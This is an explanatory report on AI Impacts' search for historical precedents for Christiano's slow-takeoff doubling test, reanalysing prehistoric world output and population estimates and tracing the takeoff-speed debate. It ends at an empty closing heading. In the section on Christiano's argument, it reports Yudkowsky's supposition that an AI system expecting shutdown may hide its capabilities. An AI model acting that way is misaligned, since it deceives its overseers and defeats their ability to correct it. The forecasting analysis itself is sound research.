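# AI Impacts on historical precedents for Christiano's slow-takeoff doubling test

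## What does Christiano's doubling test say?

AI takeoff is the transition in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small effect on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers disagree about how quickly this will happen, and often about what "quickly" means. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a definition based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow, in his sense, if the world economy completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in a single year. The research group AI Impacts later searched estimates of past world output for cases where output doubled in n years before it had completed a doubling in 4n years. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists two apparent cases, both between 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC.

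### From calendar time to world output

The debate over takeoff speed predates Christiano's definition. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected a gradual takeoff, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky thought that AI systems able to help build their own successors would far surpass human ability within a few hours to a few years. Christiano later took the gradualist side, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

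The same essay explains why people care about the answer. If takeoff is gradual, everyone can see it coming, and researchers can test safety methods on weaker systems first. Governments and large companies will also be involved, for better or worse. If takeoff is sudden, the methods have to be ready in advance, without trial and error, and whoever holds the first such system may control what follows.

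In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed in calendar time. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he measures from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it reaches strong superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists two milestones in between: a "crossover", after which most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself, and the point where a single system is as capable as the whole of human civilisation.

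These milestones are hard to date. Tobias Baumann, who proposed a different definition, argued that AI will probably surpass people in some domains but not others, so there may be no obvious moment to start measuring from. AI Impacts also found that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" to come earlier than any single year of doubling. He added that "we'll see an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling, etc." The definition requires no judgement about how intelligent a machine is. World output here is gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy in a year, adjusted for prices.

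The "etc." turns a single prediction into a general rule, which AI Impacts wrote with a variable: before output first doubles in *n* years, it has already completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less. In this report, the "doubling test" is this rule, and a "break" is a doubling that violates it. Takeoff is slow if the economy passes the test at *n* = 1 and fast if there is a break at *n* = 1. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes a third possibility, which it labels "no takeoff", in which output never doubles in a year.

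Christiano's sentence was definite enough for the forecasting site Metaculus to use it verbatim in a question opened in March 2018, Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). In April 2025, its 221 forecasters gave a 57% chance of yes. On the eight-year version, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), 45 forecasters gave 61% that September. Forecasters leaned slightly towards slow takeoff on both questions.

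### Why Christiano expected the economy to pass

Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of powerful AI's other effects, including military advantage. His argument for slow takeoff is that people can usually build a worse version of something before they can build a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of the most powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. If both premises are true, extremely powerful AI will arrive in a world that very powerful AI has already transformed. Christiano gave 50% annual growth as an example of that intermediate stage, and expected growth to take years, rather than months or decades, to rise from there to 100%.

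He thought most of the disagreement was about this earlier period. He pictured strategies for advanced AI playing out in a world already in upheaval, whereas he thought his opponents imagined a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. He thought the history of technology favoured his side, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Yudkowsky mostly objects to the second premise. A bomb either achieves a nuclear explosion or it doesn't, and he thinks truly general machine intelligence could be similar. Its precursors could share most of the technology but have little of the effect. He also raised two practical points, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* summarises. Regulators may keep useful but imperfect systems off the market for years, and a system that expects people to shut it down may hide how capable it is. Even if technical progress were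 perfectly smooth, these obstacles would stop it from showing up in GWP until late, and the economy could then fail Christiano's test.

Doubling output in *n* years requires steady annual growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1, which is 9% for eight years, 19% for four, 41% for two and 100% for one. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out to about 3.7% a year. Even a slow takeoff therefore requires growth to average about five times its recent rate for four years before the one-year doubling begins. At 50% growth, the example Christiano gives, output would double in about 1.7 years, so an economy that kept up that rate for that long would easily meet the four-year condition.

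"Slow" is an unfortunate word for this. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues this at length and prefers "smooth" and "sharp". A smooth takeoff may well start earlier, because people use AI to develop AI throughout, instead of only near the end.

### Why the two intervals must not overlap

The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, any growing economy would pass. Suppose world output grows at 3% a year until the end of 2039 and then doubles during 2040, from an index of 100 to 200. At the start of 2037 the index was about 91.5. If output grows at a constant rate through 2040, it reaches twice that level, 183, in mid-November. The economy has then doubled in slightly less than four years, several weeks before the one-year doubling is complete. But nearly all of that growth happened in 2040, and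 nobody in December 2039 had any warning.

One reader in 2018 at first thought the definition was trivially true for this reason, then worked out that Christiano had to mean two separate intervals. Later restatements make this condition explicit. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* places the four-year doubling before the "start" of the first one-year doubling, and AI Impacts checked for doublings that were complete before the faster one began. Under this stricter reading, the takeoff in the example counts as fast, which is the sensible answer, because output grew by only 13% in the four years to the end of 2039.

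### How much acceleration the test allows

The test permits a good deal of acceleration, and a simple growth model shows how much. The derivation that follows is new here; neither Christiano nor AI Impacts is its source. Let *Y* be GWP, let *a* be a positive constant, and suppose that

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*B*)

The proportional growth rate is then *aY*^*B*, so the exponent *B* controls how strongly growth feeds on the size of the economy. Integrating from *Y* to 2*Y* gives the time that a doubling takes:

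*T*(*Y*) = (1 − 2^(−*B*)) / (*aB Y*^*B*)

The next doubling starts from 2*Y*. Replacing *Y* with 2*Y* divides the doubling time by 2^*B*, so each doubling takes 2^*B* times as long as the one after it. Growth only speeds up in this model when *B* is positive, so the most recent completed doubling is the fastest so far and the only one that needs checking. The test allows a ratio of up to four, and 2^*B* equals four when *B* is 2, so the economy fails the test only if *B* exceeds 2.

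With *B* = 0 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is ln 2/*a*, the familiar result for steady exponential growth. Every doubling takes the same time as the last. An economy that doubles every 25 years goes on doing so, and never reaches a one-year doubling for the test to judge. For positive *B*, the run-up to the first one-year doubling looks like this:

| *B* | Successive doubling times (years) | Growth in output over the four years before the one-year doubling | Result at *n* = 1 |
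|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 200% | Passes |
| 2 | 16, 4, 1 | 100% | Just passes |
| 3 | 64, 8, 1 | 65% | Break |

The case *B* = 1 is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy and each doubling takes half as long as the last. It passes the test by a wide margin, so it counts as slow takeoff even though output in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes roughly this pattern in the long-run data.

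At the limit, *B* = 2, Christiano would still call takeoff slow, even though it would be very quick in calendar time. An economy that had just finished a 24-year doubling would begin its first one-year doubling less than seven years later.

Real economies need not follow a single smooth curve, and the simplest alternative is an abrupt switch between two steady growth rates. Suppose output has always doubled every *D* years, then suddenly starts doubling every *n* years. Every doubling before the switch took *D* years, so the switch is a break whenever *D* is more than four times *n*. If output had been doubling every 25 years, a switch to doubling every seven years (about 10% annual growth) would pass the test, but a switch to every six years (about 12%) would fail. Growth of 12% is far below what people usually mean by an AI takeoff, so the general rule can be very demanding when there is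 no transition period.

An economy can pass the test at *n* = 1 if it goes through a long enough intermediate stage. Say growth goes from a 25-year doubling to a two-year doubling and then to a one-year doubling. If the middle stage lasts at least about 22 months, output will have doubled within the four years before the final switch, and the takeoff counts as slow. The same economy still fails the general rule at *n* = 2, because it went straight from 25 years to two without the eight-year doubling that Christiano's "etc." requires. An economy can therefore satisfy his headline definition while violating the general rule.

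Steady progress in AI does not guarantee a pass either. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't, and points out that the first can grow for years before it is large enough to affect the total noticeably. A reply to that post, evidently by Christiano, gives a numerical example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI and human output are equal, at one unit each, because a year later AI produces three units and the total has risen from two to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was close to zero and the total was about one unit. With a little growth in human output, the economy only just completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins.

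So the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is roughly where AI output triples every year. If AI output quadruples every year and human output stays flat, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do, and total output has grown by only about 50% over the preceding four years. That is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate. The reply raised its author's probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability on worlds close to the boundary. It also gave reasons why the simple model could mislead. The main reason takeoff might be slower than the model predicts is complementarity. If people and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, AI adds to output earlier, and the economy has longer to accelerate.

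The historical version of the test requires only data on total world output over time. The test is whether those data contain a break, defined as a doubling of output more than four times as fast as any doubling completed before it began.

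## What did AI Impacts find?

AI Impacts studies how human-level AI might affect the world. Katja Grace started it in 2014 with Paul Christiano, whose rule it later tested. It publishes much of its work as short web pages on single questions, which it intends to keep revising. The group published the page on doublings, which is only a few hundred words long, on 14 April 2020 and last updated it on 15 September that year. In a list of the year's work, AI Impacts (2020) names Daniel Kokotajlo as the page's primary author, and he is also its corresponding author. Lawfare's contributor page, *Daniel Kokotajlo*, describes him as a former OpenAI researcher and the executive director of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

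AI Impacts asked whether a takeoff faster than Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be historically unprecedented. World output has never doubled in one year, so AI Impacts could only look for precedents among longer doublings.

### The method

The figures came from Wikipedia's table of gross world product, as it stood in August 2019. Most of that table comes from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), in which the economist J. Bradford De Long multiplied estimates of population by estimates of output per person and published three versions of the result. Wikipedia copies the version he prefers, with a few trivial differences that don't affect the findings. For example, it gives 25.23 instead of 25.53 for AD 800, and it moves his 1340 figure to 1350. Amounts are in billions of 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

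For each date in the table, AI Impacts worked out how long output had taken to double and compared this with the shortest doubling completed earlier. For example, De Long puts output at 1.59 in 3,000 BC, and half of that is 0.795. Output was 0.77 in 4,000 BC, so it would have reached 0.795 in about 3,956 BC if growth was steady over the millennium. The doubling that ended in 3,000 BC therefore took about 956 years. The fastest earlier doubling ended in 4,000 BC and took about 5,471 years. That is 5.7 times as long, and any ratio above four counts as a break.

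A footnote on the page links to a spreadsheet. In what appears to be that spreadsheet, each row lists a date, output, the annual growth rate, the year when output was half as large, and the number of years it took to double. Column G divides the shortest earlier doubling time by that row's doubling time. This ratio exceeds four in only two rows, 3,000 BC (5.7) and 4,000 BC (11.6), which are the two breaks that AI Impacts reports. The next highest value is 2.75, for 1850.

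On 13 May 2020, a month after publication, AI Impacts added a note that the sheet was "temporarily wrong". The note is still there, without an explanation. We found one error, though it may not be the one AI Impacts meant. A column that should contain the shortest doubling completed before the current one began sometimes includes doublings that ended later. In the 4,000 BC row, the current doubling began in about 9,471 BC, but the sheet compares it with one that ended in 5,000 BC. Christiano's test has to exclude this overlap. Excluding it raises the ratio for that row from 11.6 to about 22, so the error made the break look smaller than it is.

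### The two breaks

AI Impacts is more confident about the later break. Between 4,000 BC and 3,000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. Between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The group calls this case "less clear" because the data are sparse, but thinks an earlier doubling that fast is unlikely. It also notes that the period roughly coincides with the start of farming, which it dates to around 9,000 BC.

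A footnote explains "unlikely" by estimating how long a doubling would have taken at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC. According to the footnote, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, and a doubling would have required $1.8 billion. Both numbers are ten times too large. De Long's figures rise by $0.06 billion, from $0.31 billion in 25,000 BC to $0.37 billion in 10,000 BC, and a doubling that ended at $0.37 billion would have required about $0.18 billion. The footnote's answer of around 45,000 years is still correct because it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. AI Impacts adds that if growth had been speeding up, the doubling would have taken even longer. Assuming steady percentage growth between De Long's dates gives about 130,000 years.

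The weak point is that De Long has no estimate between 300,000 BC, when he puts output at 0.09, and 25,000 BC, when he puts it at 0.31. If output stayed at 0.09 until about 68,000 BC and then grew steadily to 0.31, it would have doubled every 24,000 years during that growth, and the earlier of the two breaks would disappear. The later break would remain by a wide margin, since only a doubling in 4,000 years or less could remove it.

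The spreadsheet contains a similar case. A second set of columns repeats the calculation for population alone, using a different table from Wikipedia. In that table, population rounds to zero million in 70,000 BC and reaches four million by 10,000 BC, which implies that it doubled about every 7,400 years before farming. Population then took roughly 7,400 years to double again by 4,000 BC, so growth did not speed up in that period. The doubling between 4,000 BC and 3,000 BC still stands out, with a ratio of seven. This supports AI Impacts' ranking of the two cases, even though the earlier one has a much larger ratio in De Long's figures.

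### How much the start date matters

AI Impacts describes the breaks as two separate periods, but those periods depend on which dates the table includes. The calculation below is new and uses De Long's preferred figures. For each date, it finds how long output then took to double, assuming a constant percentage growth rate between estimates, and compares that time with the fastest doubling completed by that date.

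| Start of doubling | Output at start (billions of 1990 dollars) | Years to double | Fastest earlier doubling (years) | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 BC | 0.31 | 20,500 | 154,000 | 7.5 | Break |
| 10,000 BC | 0.37 | 5,900 | 130,000 | 22 | Break |
| 8,000 BC | 0.43 | 4,150 | 98,400 | 24 | Break |
| 5,000 BC | 0.51 | 1,390 | 63,400 | 46 | Break |
| 4,000 BC | 0.77 | 956 | 5,470 | 5.7 | Break |
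| 3,000 BC | 1.59 | 1,060 | 956 | 0.9 | Passes |
| AD 1300 | 32.09 | 233 | 433 | 1.9 | Passes |
| AD 1800 | 175.24 | 48 | 133 | 2.8 | Passes |

Moving the start from 4,000 BC to 5,000 BC raises the ratio from 5.7 to 46. The doubling that starts in 5,000 BC is slower, at about 1,400 years instead of 956, but the fastest doubling before it was slower by a much larger factor. As of 5,000 BC, the fastest doubling had taken about 63,000 years, nearly all of it before farming. Output then grew by half over the next thousand years, which completed a doubling that had begun in about 9,500 BC. That doubling took about 5,500 years and already included much of the acceleration, so the ratio from 4,000 BC is lower.

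When dates between those in the table are included, the economy fails the doubling test for every *n* from about 960 years to about 38,500 years, and passes for every shorter doubling on record. The upper limit depends on the assumption that growth was steady across the long gap in De Long's data. AI Impacts' two cases, at 1,000 and 6,000 years, fall within this range. The doublings that fail the test began between about 43,000 BC and 4,000 BC, but all of them ended between about 4,700 BC and 3,000 BC. Those that began tens of thousands of years before farming fail only because they lasted long enough to include the rapid growth at the end.

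De Long's figures have two steps. Annual growth rises from about 0.001% before 10,000 BC to between 0.006% and 0.008% for the next five thousand years. It then jumps to 0.04% after 5,000 BC and 0.07% after 4,000 BC. The first step alone would have been enough for a break. If growth had continued at its 8,000–5,000 BC rate, output would have doubled from its 10,000 BC level by about AD 1500. That doubling would have taken more than 11,000 years, but it would still have been about 11 times as fast as any before it.

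But output grew by only 38% between 10,000 BC and 5,000 BC, so this intermediate stage ended before the economy had doubled at the new rate. The two cases are better seen as one long acceleration than as two independent precedents.

### The case AI Impacts rejected

AI Impacts also considered the three centuries after AD 1300, but rejected them as a break at *n* = 300. Output more than doubled over that period, from 32.09 to 77.01. (The page calls this a doubling of "GWP growth", but evidently means GWP.) Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. AI Impacts rejected the break because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and an earlier doubling counts however long ago it was.

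De Long's figures imply that output doubled in about 430 years, from 1,000 BC to about 570 BC, so a 300-year doubling was well within the limit of four. Output also fell by 19% between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery. AI Impacts suggests that this recovery may make the 300-year doubling a different kind of case from the ones it was looking for. Measured from the peak in 1100 instead of the low point in 1300, output took about 520 years to double, longer than the doubling that began in 1,000 BC.

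### Why the Industrial Revolution passes

The Industrial Revolution, the obvious candidate for a break, was not one. From 1800, output doubled in about 48 years. The previous doubling, which ended in 1800, had taken about 133 years, so the ratio is 2.8. Choosing a different start date makes little difference. The highest ratio is only 3.0, from a start in about 1779, when the next doubling took 60 years and the fastest completed one had taken 179.

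It passes because growth had already been speeding up for some time. In the spreadsheet, the doubling that ended in 1700 took 261 years, the one that ended in 1750 took 217 and the one that ended in 1800 took 133. These intervals overlap heavily, so they aren't successive doublings, but the shortest doubling time so far kept falling before industrial growth took over. In 4,000 BC, by contrast, the economy had completed only one doubling that included any of the faster growth.

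AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. On a log-log graph of output against doubling time, the Industrial Revolution appears "almost perfectly on trend". The group calls this a very crude analysis and says it has no considered view on the question.

Its earlier page on historical growth gives an idea of how steep that trend is, using De Long's version without an adjustment for new kinds of goods. AI Impacts found that when the economy doubles, the amount it adds each year rises by a factor of 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, which corresponds to a *B* of 0.5 to 0.75 in the growth model above. Each doubling would then take only about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the next, so an economy that followed the trend exactly would never produce a break.

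## How reliable are the figures behind the precedents?

De Long had to estimate world output in 4,000 BC because nobody measured it at the time. His population figures come from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. For income per person, he used the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures back to 1820 and inferred earlier incomes from population growth.

Between about 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with an extra $1,165 of average income per person. De Long assumed that this relationship holds for poor societies in general, because people with more than they need to survive raise more children. He could then estimate income from population growth. In Kremer's figures, population grows by about 0.07% a year between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, so De Long's method adds only about $80 to a base of roughly $340.

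Income per person therefore hardly changes in prehistory. In De Long's preferred version, it rises by half from 10,000 BC to AD 1500, while population rises about a hundredfold. AI Impacts' precedents are in effect claims about how fast the human population grew.

Even the small changes in income are doubtful. De Long expanded his explanation in a reprint of the original paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), remarking that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from slow population growth. He also argues there that early farmers were shorter and worse nourished than the foragers before them. That would suggest income fell, but his figures show it rising by about a fifth between 10,000 and 3,000 BC. There is no obvious series to check them against, since Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) starts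 only in AD 1.

### Three versions, one population series

De Long's preferred version multiplies the growth in income since 1800 by four, to allow for goods that didn't exist before then. A second version, "ex-Nordhaus", leaves out this adjustment. The third holds income at $115 until 1500, as Maddison preferred, so that output is simply a headcount in dollars. Here is the doubling test for 4,000 BC in all three, again assuming steady growth between dates:

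| Version | Years to double from 4,000 BC | Fastest earlier doubling (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 956 | 5,470 | 5.7 |
| Ex-Nordhaus | 950 | 5,630 | 5.9 |
| Constant income before 1500 | 1,000 | 16,970 | 17 |

The break appears in each version, but the first two rows are effectively the same test. The new-goods adjustment divides every figure up to 1800 by about 3.7, which doesn't change doubling times in that period, and the small difference between the rows comes from rounding. The adjustment only matters for the Industrial Revolution. Without it, the ratio for the doubling that began in 1800 falls from 2.8 to 1.7, so the economy passes the test more easily.

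The third ratio is so much higher because Kremer's population figures fall just short of doubling between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, rising from 4 million to 7 million. De Long's inferred 17% rise in income over the same period is just enough to make output double. Without that rise, the doubling that ended in 4,000 BC has to start in about 21,000 BC, well within the foraging era.

De Long thought that another source for population would have made no difference, because almost all the estimates he found were close together, though he added that this didn't make them correct. Newberry (2023) explains in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* that the estimates agree because researchers mostly adjust one another's figures, so few are independent. Kremer relied mainly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and on a 1960 article by Edward Deevey for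 dates before 10,000 BC. McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for that era partly on the population density of modern gorillas.

Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, which cover both of AI Impacts' breaks, have even less evidence behind them. Ben Garfinkel writes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020) that they seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

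An ancient historian makes a related complaint in Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*. People who compile world population tables tend to assume exponential growth and choose numbers to fit, so citing the tables as evidence of smooth growth is circular. Serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though census figures survive.

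### How many people were alive in 5,000 BC?

De Long mentions one dissenter, Blaxter (1986), whose estimate of the population around 5,000 BC was some eight times as large as those of other authorities. Kremer's figure for that date is 5 million, so Blaxter's would be about 40 million.

If population grew steadily from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 40 million in 5,000 BC, it doubled about every 1,500 years. The fastest earlier doubling in Kremer's series took about 132,000 years, so the ratio of doubling times at the start of farming is almost 90. But the later break disappears. Kremer's population doesn't reach 40 million until about 1400 BC. If his figures from then on are right, population barely grew for 3,500 years after 5,000 BC, and there was no thousand-year doubling. If population crashed to Kremer's 7 million by 4,000 BC, the doubling that followed was a recovery and only 1.5 times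 as fast as the ones before. Either way, the acceleration happens at least a thousand years earlier than in De Long's series.

Like the 1986 outlier, the most widely used modern reconstruction, HYDE (the History Database of the Global Environment), has far more people than Kremer in 5,000 BC. Our World in Data (2026) uses HYDE for all its population figures before 1800. The newest release, Klein Goldewijk's *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget* (2025), is version 3.5, which adds radiocarbon evidence on when farming began in different parts of Eurasia. The calculation here uses growth rates for each millennium from *The lost millennium*, an essay on ancient population growth. Applied to 4.5 million people in 10,000 BC, those rates give about 234 million in AD 1. PBL and Utrecht University's *HYDE* page gives 232 million for version 3.3, so the rates match that version well.

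The table below shows the results of rerunning the test with HYDE's population figures and income held constant. HYDE starts in 10,000 BC, so the earlier figures are Kremer's.

| Start of doubling | Kremer (millions) | HYDE (millions) | Years to double in HYDE | Fastest earlier doubling (years) | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 4.5 | 2,730 | 105,000 | 39 | Break |
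| 8,000 BC | 4.5 | 7.3 | 2,260 | 12,200 | 5.4 | Break |
| 5,000 BC | 5 | 19 | 1,650 | 2,020 | 1.2 | Passes |
| 4,000 BC | 7 | 29 | 1,530 | 1,770 | 1.2 | Passes |
| 3,000 BC | 14 | 45 | 1,490 | 1,630 | 1.1 | Passes |
| 1,000 BC | 50 | 111 | 930 | 1,470 | 1.6 | Passes |

In HYDE, the 4,000 BC break disappears by a wide margin. Population had already doubled twice between 10,000 and 5,000 BC, so the next doubling was not unusual. The break at the start of farming remains, with a ratio of 39 instead of the 22 in De Long's series. Every doubling that began between about 7,700 BC and 1,000 BC passes the doubling test. De Long's rule for income would change little, because HYDE's growth rates before 1,000 BC differ by less than 0.03 percentage points.

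Newberry prefers HYDE to the alternatives from 5,000 BC onwards, but describes it as essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones. That can't be right for the period that matters here, since HYDE has almost four times as many people as Kremer in 5,000 BC. HYDE is also questionable, because its growth rate rises in every millennium from 10,000 to 2,000 BC, which is suspiciously regular for a world of famines, migrations and epidemics. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) puts the population in 10,000 BC at 4.4 million, with a range from under 10,000 people to 8.9 million. The later break in growth therefore depends on whose guess one uses, though HYDE doesn't show that growth was smooth after 5,000 BC.

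### Were there faster doublings before farming?

The break at the start of farming depends on a different claim, that world population had never doubled nearly that fast before. The average doubling time before farming is fairly secure. Kremer's figures rise from 125,000 people in one million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, which is five doublings at roughly 200,000 years each. If the later figure were ten times too low, the average would still be about 120,000 years. But the doubling test compares each doubling with the *fastest* earlier one, and population could have grown slowly on average while booming and crashing many times.

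Foragers can multiply quickly. Tallavaara and Jørgensen's *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (2020) gives growth rates of 0.26% to 2% a year for five forager groups that anthropologists have studied. At 1%, a population doubles in 70 years. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Scandinavia from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century show growth of 1–3% a year in good periods, but also sudden collapses. In one Finnish region, the population grew rapidly and then crashed between 1645 and 1655, amid complaints of hunger and scarce game.

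Archaeologists estimate much slower growth for prehistory. They usually treat the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from a period as a rough measure of how many people lived then. Each date is uncertain, so they spread it over the calendar years it could represent and add up the results. This method gives an estimate that the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago.

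Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether population reconstructions based on radiocarbon dates could miss booms and crashes. They simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 artificial radiocarbon dates from it, and reconstructed its history in the usual way. The reconstruction followed the long-term average but missed the cycles. They conclude that archaeological growth rates mostly track how many people the environment could support, and note that the prehistoric parts of global population curves are usually assumptions.

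Local booms alone don't amount to a doubling of *world* population, because some regions grow while others shrink. If the whole world had once sustained growth of even 0.04% a year, its population would have doubled in about 1,700 years, fast enough to remove both breaks. But the Wyoming and Colorado estimate comes from a continent that people had settled fairly recently, and it mostly covers a period after farming had begun elsewhere.

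A change in climate is a better candidate, since it could affect population in many regions at once. Suppose that the coldest part of the last ice age halved world population, and that it recovered over ten thousand years, which requires growth of only 0.007% a year. That doubling would be fast enough to remove the break at the start of farming both in De Long's figures, where it would have to take less than about 24,000 years, and in HYDE, where the limit is about 10,900. Kremer has no estimate between 25,000 and 10,000 BC, so his series couldn't show such a dip. There is no direct evidence of a dip this large, and AI Impacts might discount a recovery, as it did for the centuries after AD 1300. The 4,000 BC break in De Long's figures would remain, because the recovery would be too slow to remove it.

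How populations changed when people took up farming is also less clear than a world total suggests. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, which compares radiocarbon dates with the ages of people in cemeteries, reports major growth followed by collapse across the continent. In the central Mediterranean, the population rose markedly when farming arrived around 6100 BC and peaked about six centuries later, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* reports that in Kyushu, in southern Japan, the growth rate changed about a hundred years after the first rice farming.

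These jumps can disappear when researchers combine regions. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* pools radiocarbon dates from Europe and the Near East and finds steady growth of about 0.04% a year, with no long-term break from the trend among the last foragers. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so a sharp local change could easily look gradual in the combined data. The paper is probably the best evidence against a break at the start of farming, although it covers only one part of the world and can also miss short booms.

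A 2011 genetic study cited by Newberry suggests the opposite. It found that farming allowed population to grow five times as fast as in earlier hunter-gatherer expansions, which is just enough for a break if taken literally. But a commenter on Garfinkel's essay warned that genetic studies estimate "effective population size", a measure of genetic diversity that can fall even while the number of people rises.

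### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

Garfinkel wanted to know whether growth had been hyperbolic since the start of farming, as Kremer argued, and wasn't testing Christiano's rule. He fitted the growth model described earlier to data on population instead of output and estimated the exponent *B*, which is zero for exponential growth and one for Kremer's hyperbolic growth.

He started in 10,000 BC, added later dates one by one, and found that *B* was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, *B* was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of one data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5,000 BC. Without that point, the evidence of acceleration before the Industrial Revolution disappeared.

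He put little weight on these results because he thought the data were close to armchair guesses. He preferred the radiocarbon studies, most of which show short bursts of growth followed by flat or falling numbers, though he thought there was about a one in three chance that they were useless for this question. He concluded that we are largely ignorant about growth before modern times. He leaned towards the view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change in how economies grow, and thought most prominent economic historians share that view.

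Christiano agreed that much of the data was made up, but argued that if the numbers are worthless, people should go back to whatever they found plausible beforehand. He found random but continuous acceleration simpler than a few separate jumps. The idea of separate revolutions comes from the same sort of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. Christiano also doubted that radiocarbon dates can measure a change in growth when people change how they live, because people then leave different remains behind.

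He was more sympathetic to the idea that growth jumped at the start of farming. Total food is what people find plus what they grow, and the amount they find may stay roughly constant while the amount they grow keeps rising. Once farmed food makes up a large share of the total, overall growth can speed up quite suddenly. He thought the case for a similar jump in the past 10,000 years was much weaker.

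David Roodman, who had modelled long-run growth himself, objected that Garfinkel had used the wrong threshold for *B*, since growth accelerates whenever *B* is above zero. Garfinkel accepted the point. Roodman's estimate of *B* for world output since 10,000 BC was about 0.55. All these values give the same result on the doubling test, though, because smooth growth produces a break only if *B* is above 2, and nobody in the exchange proposed a value close to that. If the break at the start of farming is real, it needs a jump of the kind Christiano described, or a great deal of noise.

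### Which break is safer?

AI Impacts was more confident about the later break, which is reasonable with De Long's figures because the long gaps in his series before 10,000 BC mainly weaken the evidence for the earlier one. But the later break depends on Kremer's estimate for 5,000 BC, which implies that population grew by only a quarter in the first five thousand years of farming. If that estimate were 8 million instead of 5 million, one doubling since the start of farming would already be complete by 5,000 BC. With steady growth from there to his 14 million in 3,000 BC, every doubling that began after 5,000 BC would pass the test. HYDE's estimate for 5,000 BC is more than twice 8 million, and Blaxter's is five times 8 million.

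The earlier break appears in all three of De Long's versions, in HYDE and with Blaxter's estimate, but this agreement adds only limited support because all of these calculations use Kremer's figures for the time before 10,000 BC. With any of the data, it is hard to avoid finding a large increase in *average* growth after farming began. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that no earlier doubling came within a factor of four, and weaker still for the 4,000 BC break.

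## What do the precedents imply for AI takeoff?

In a 2021 comment thread, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30% and described his threshold for one as "roughly set to break any plausible quantitative historical precedent". Another commenter pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents, both around the agricultural revolution, though in a single dataset.

Christiano replied "Yeah, I think this was wrong" and rewrote his comment. In the new version, he still meant the threshold to be faster than any precedent, but said it was probably similar to "the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000x". He distrusted the figures and suspected future revisions would soften the jumps, but thought a factor of four still wouldn't look very strange. He couldn't remember exactly how he had chosen that factor, though he had probably looked at the same data.

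His comparison is about right, since AI Impacts' two doublings took 1,000 and 6,000 years and would each take one year if sped up by those factors. His guess about revisions is half right so far, because HYDE's population figures remove the later break but make the earlier one larger.

The concession didn't change his forecast. His main argument for slow takeoff, that people build worse versions of a technology before better ones, doesn't depend on a historical record without exceptions. He put a 10–20% probability on the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines, similar to his probability for several other strange outcomes, such as no singularity at all, or a single dominant power that halts growth before output ever doubles in four years.

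### From precedent to probability

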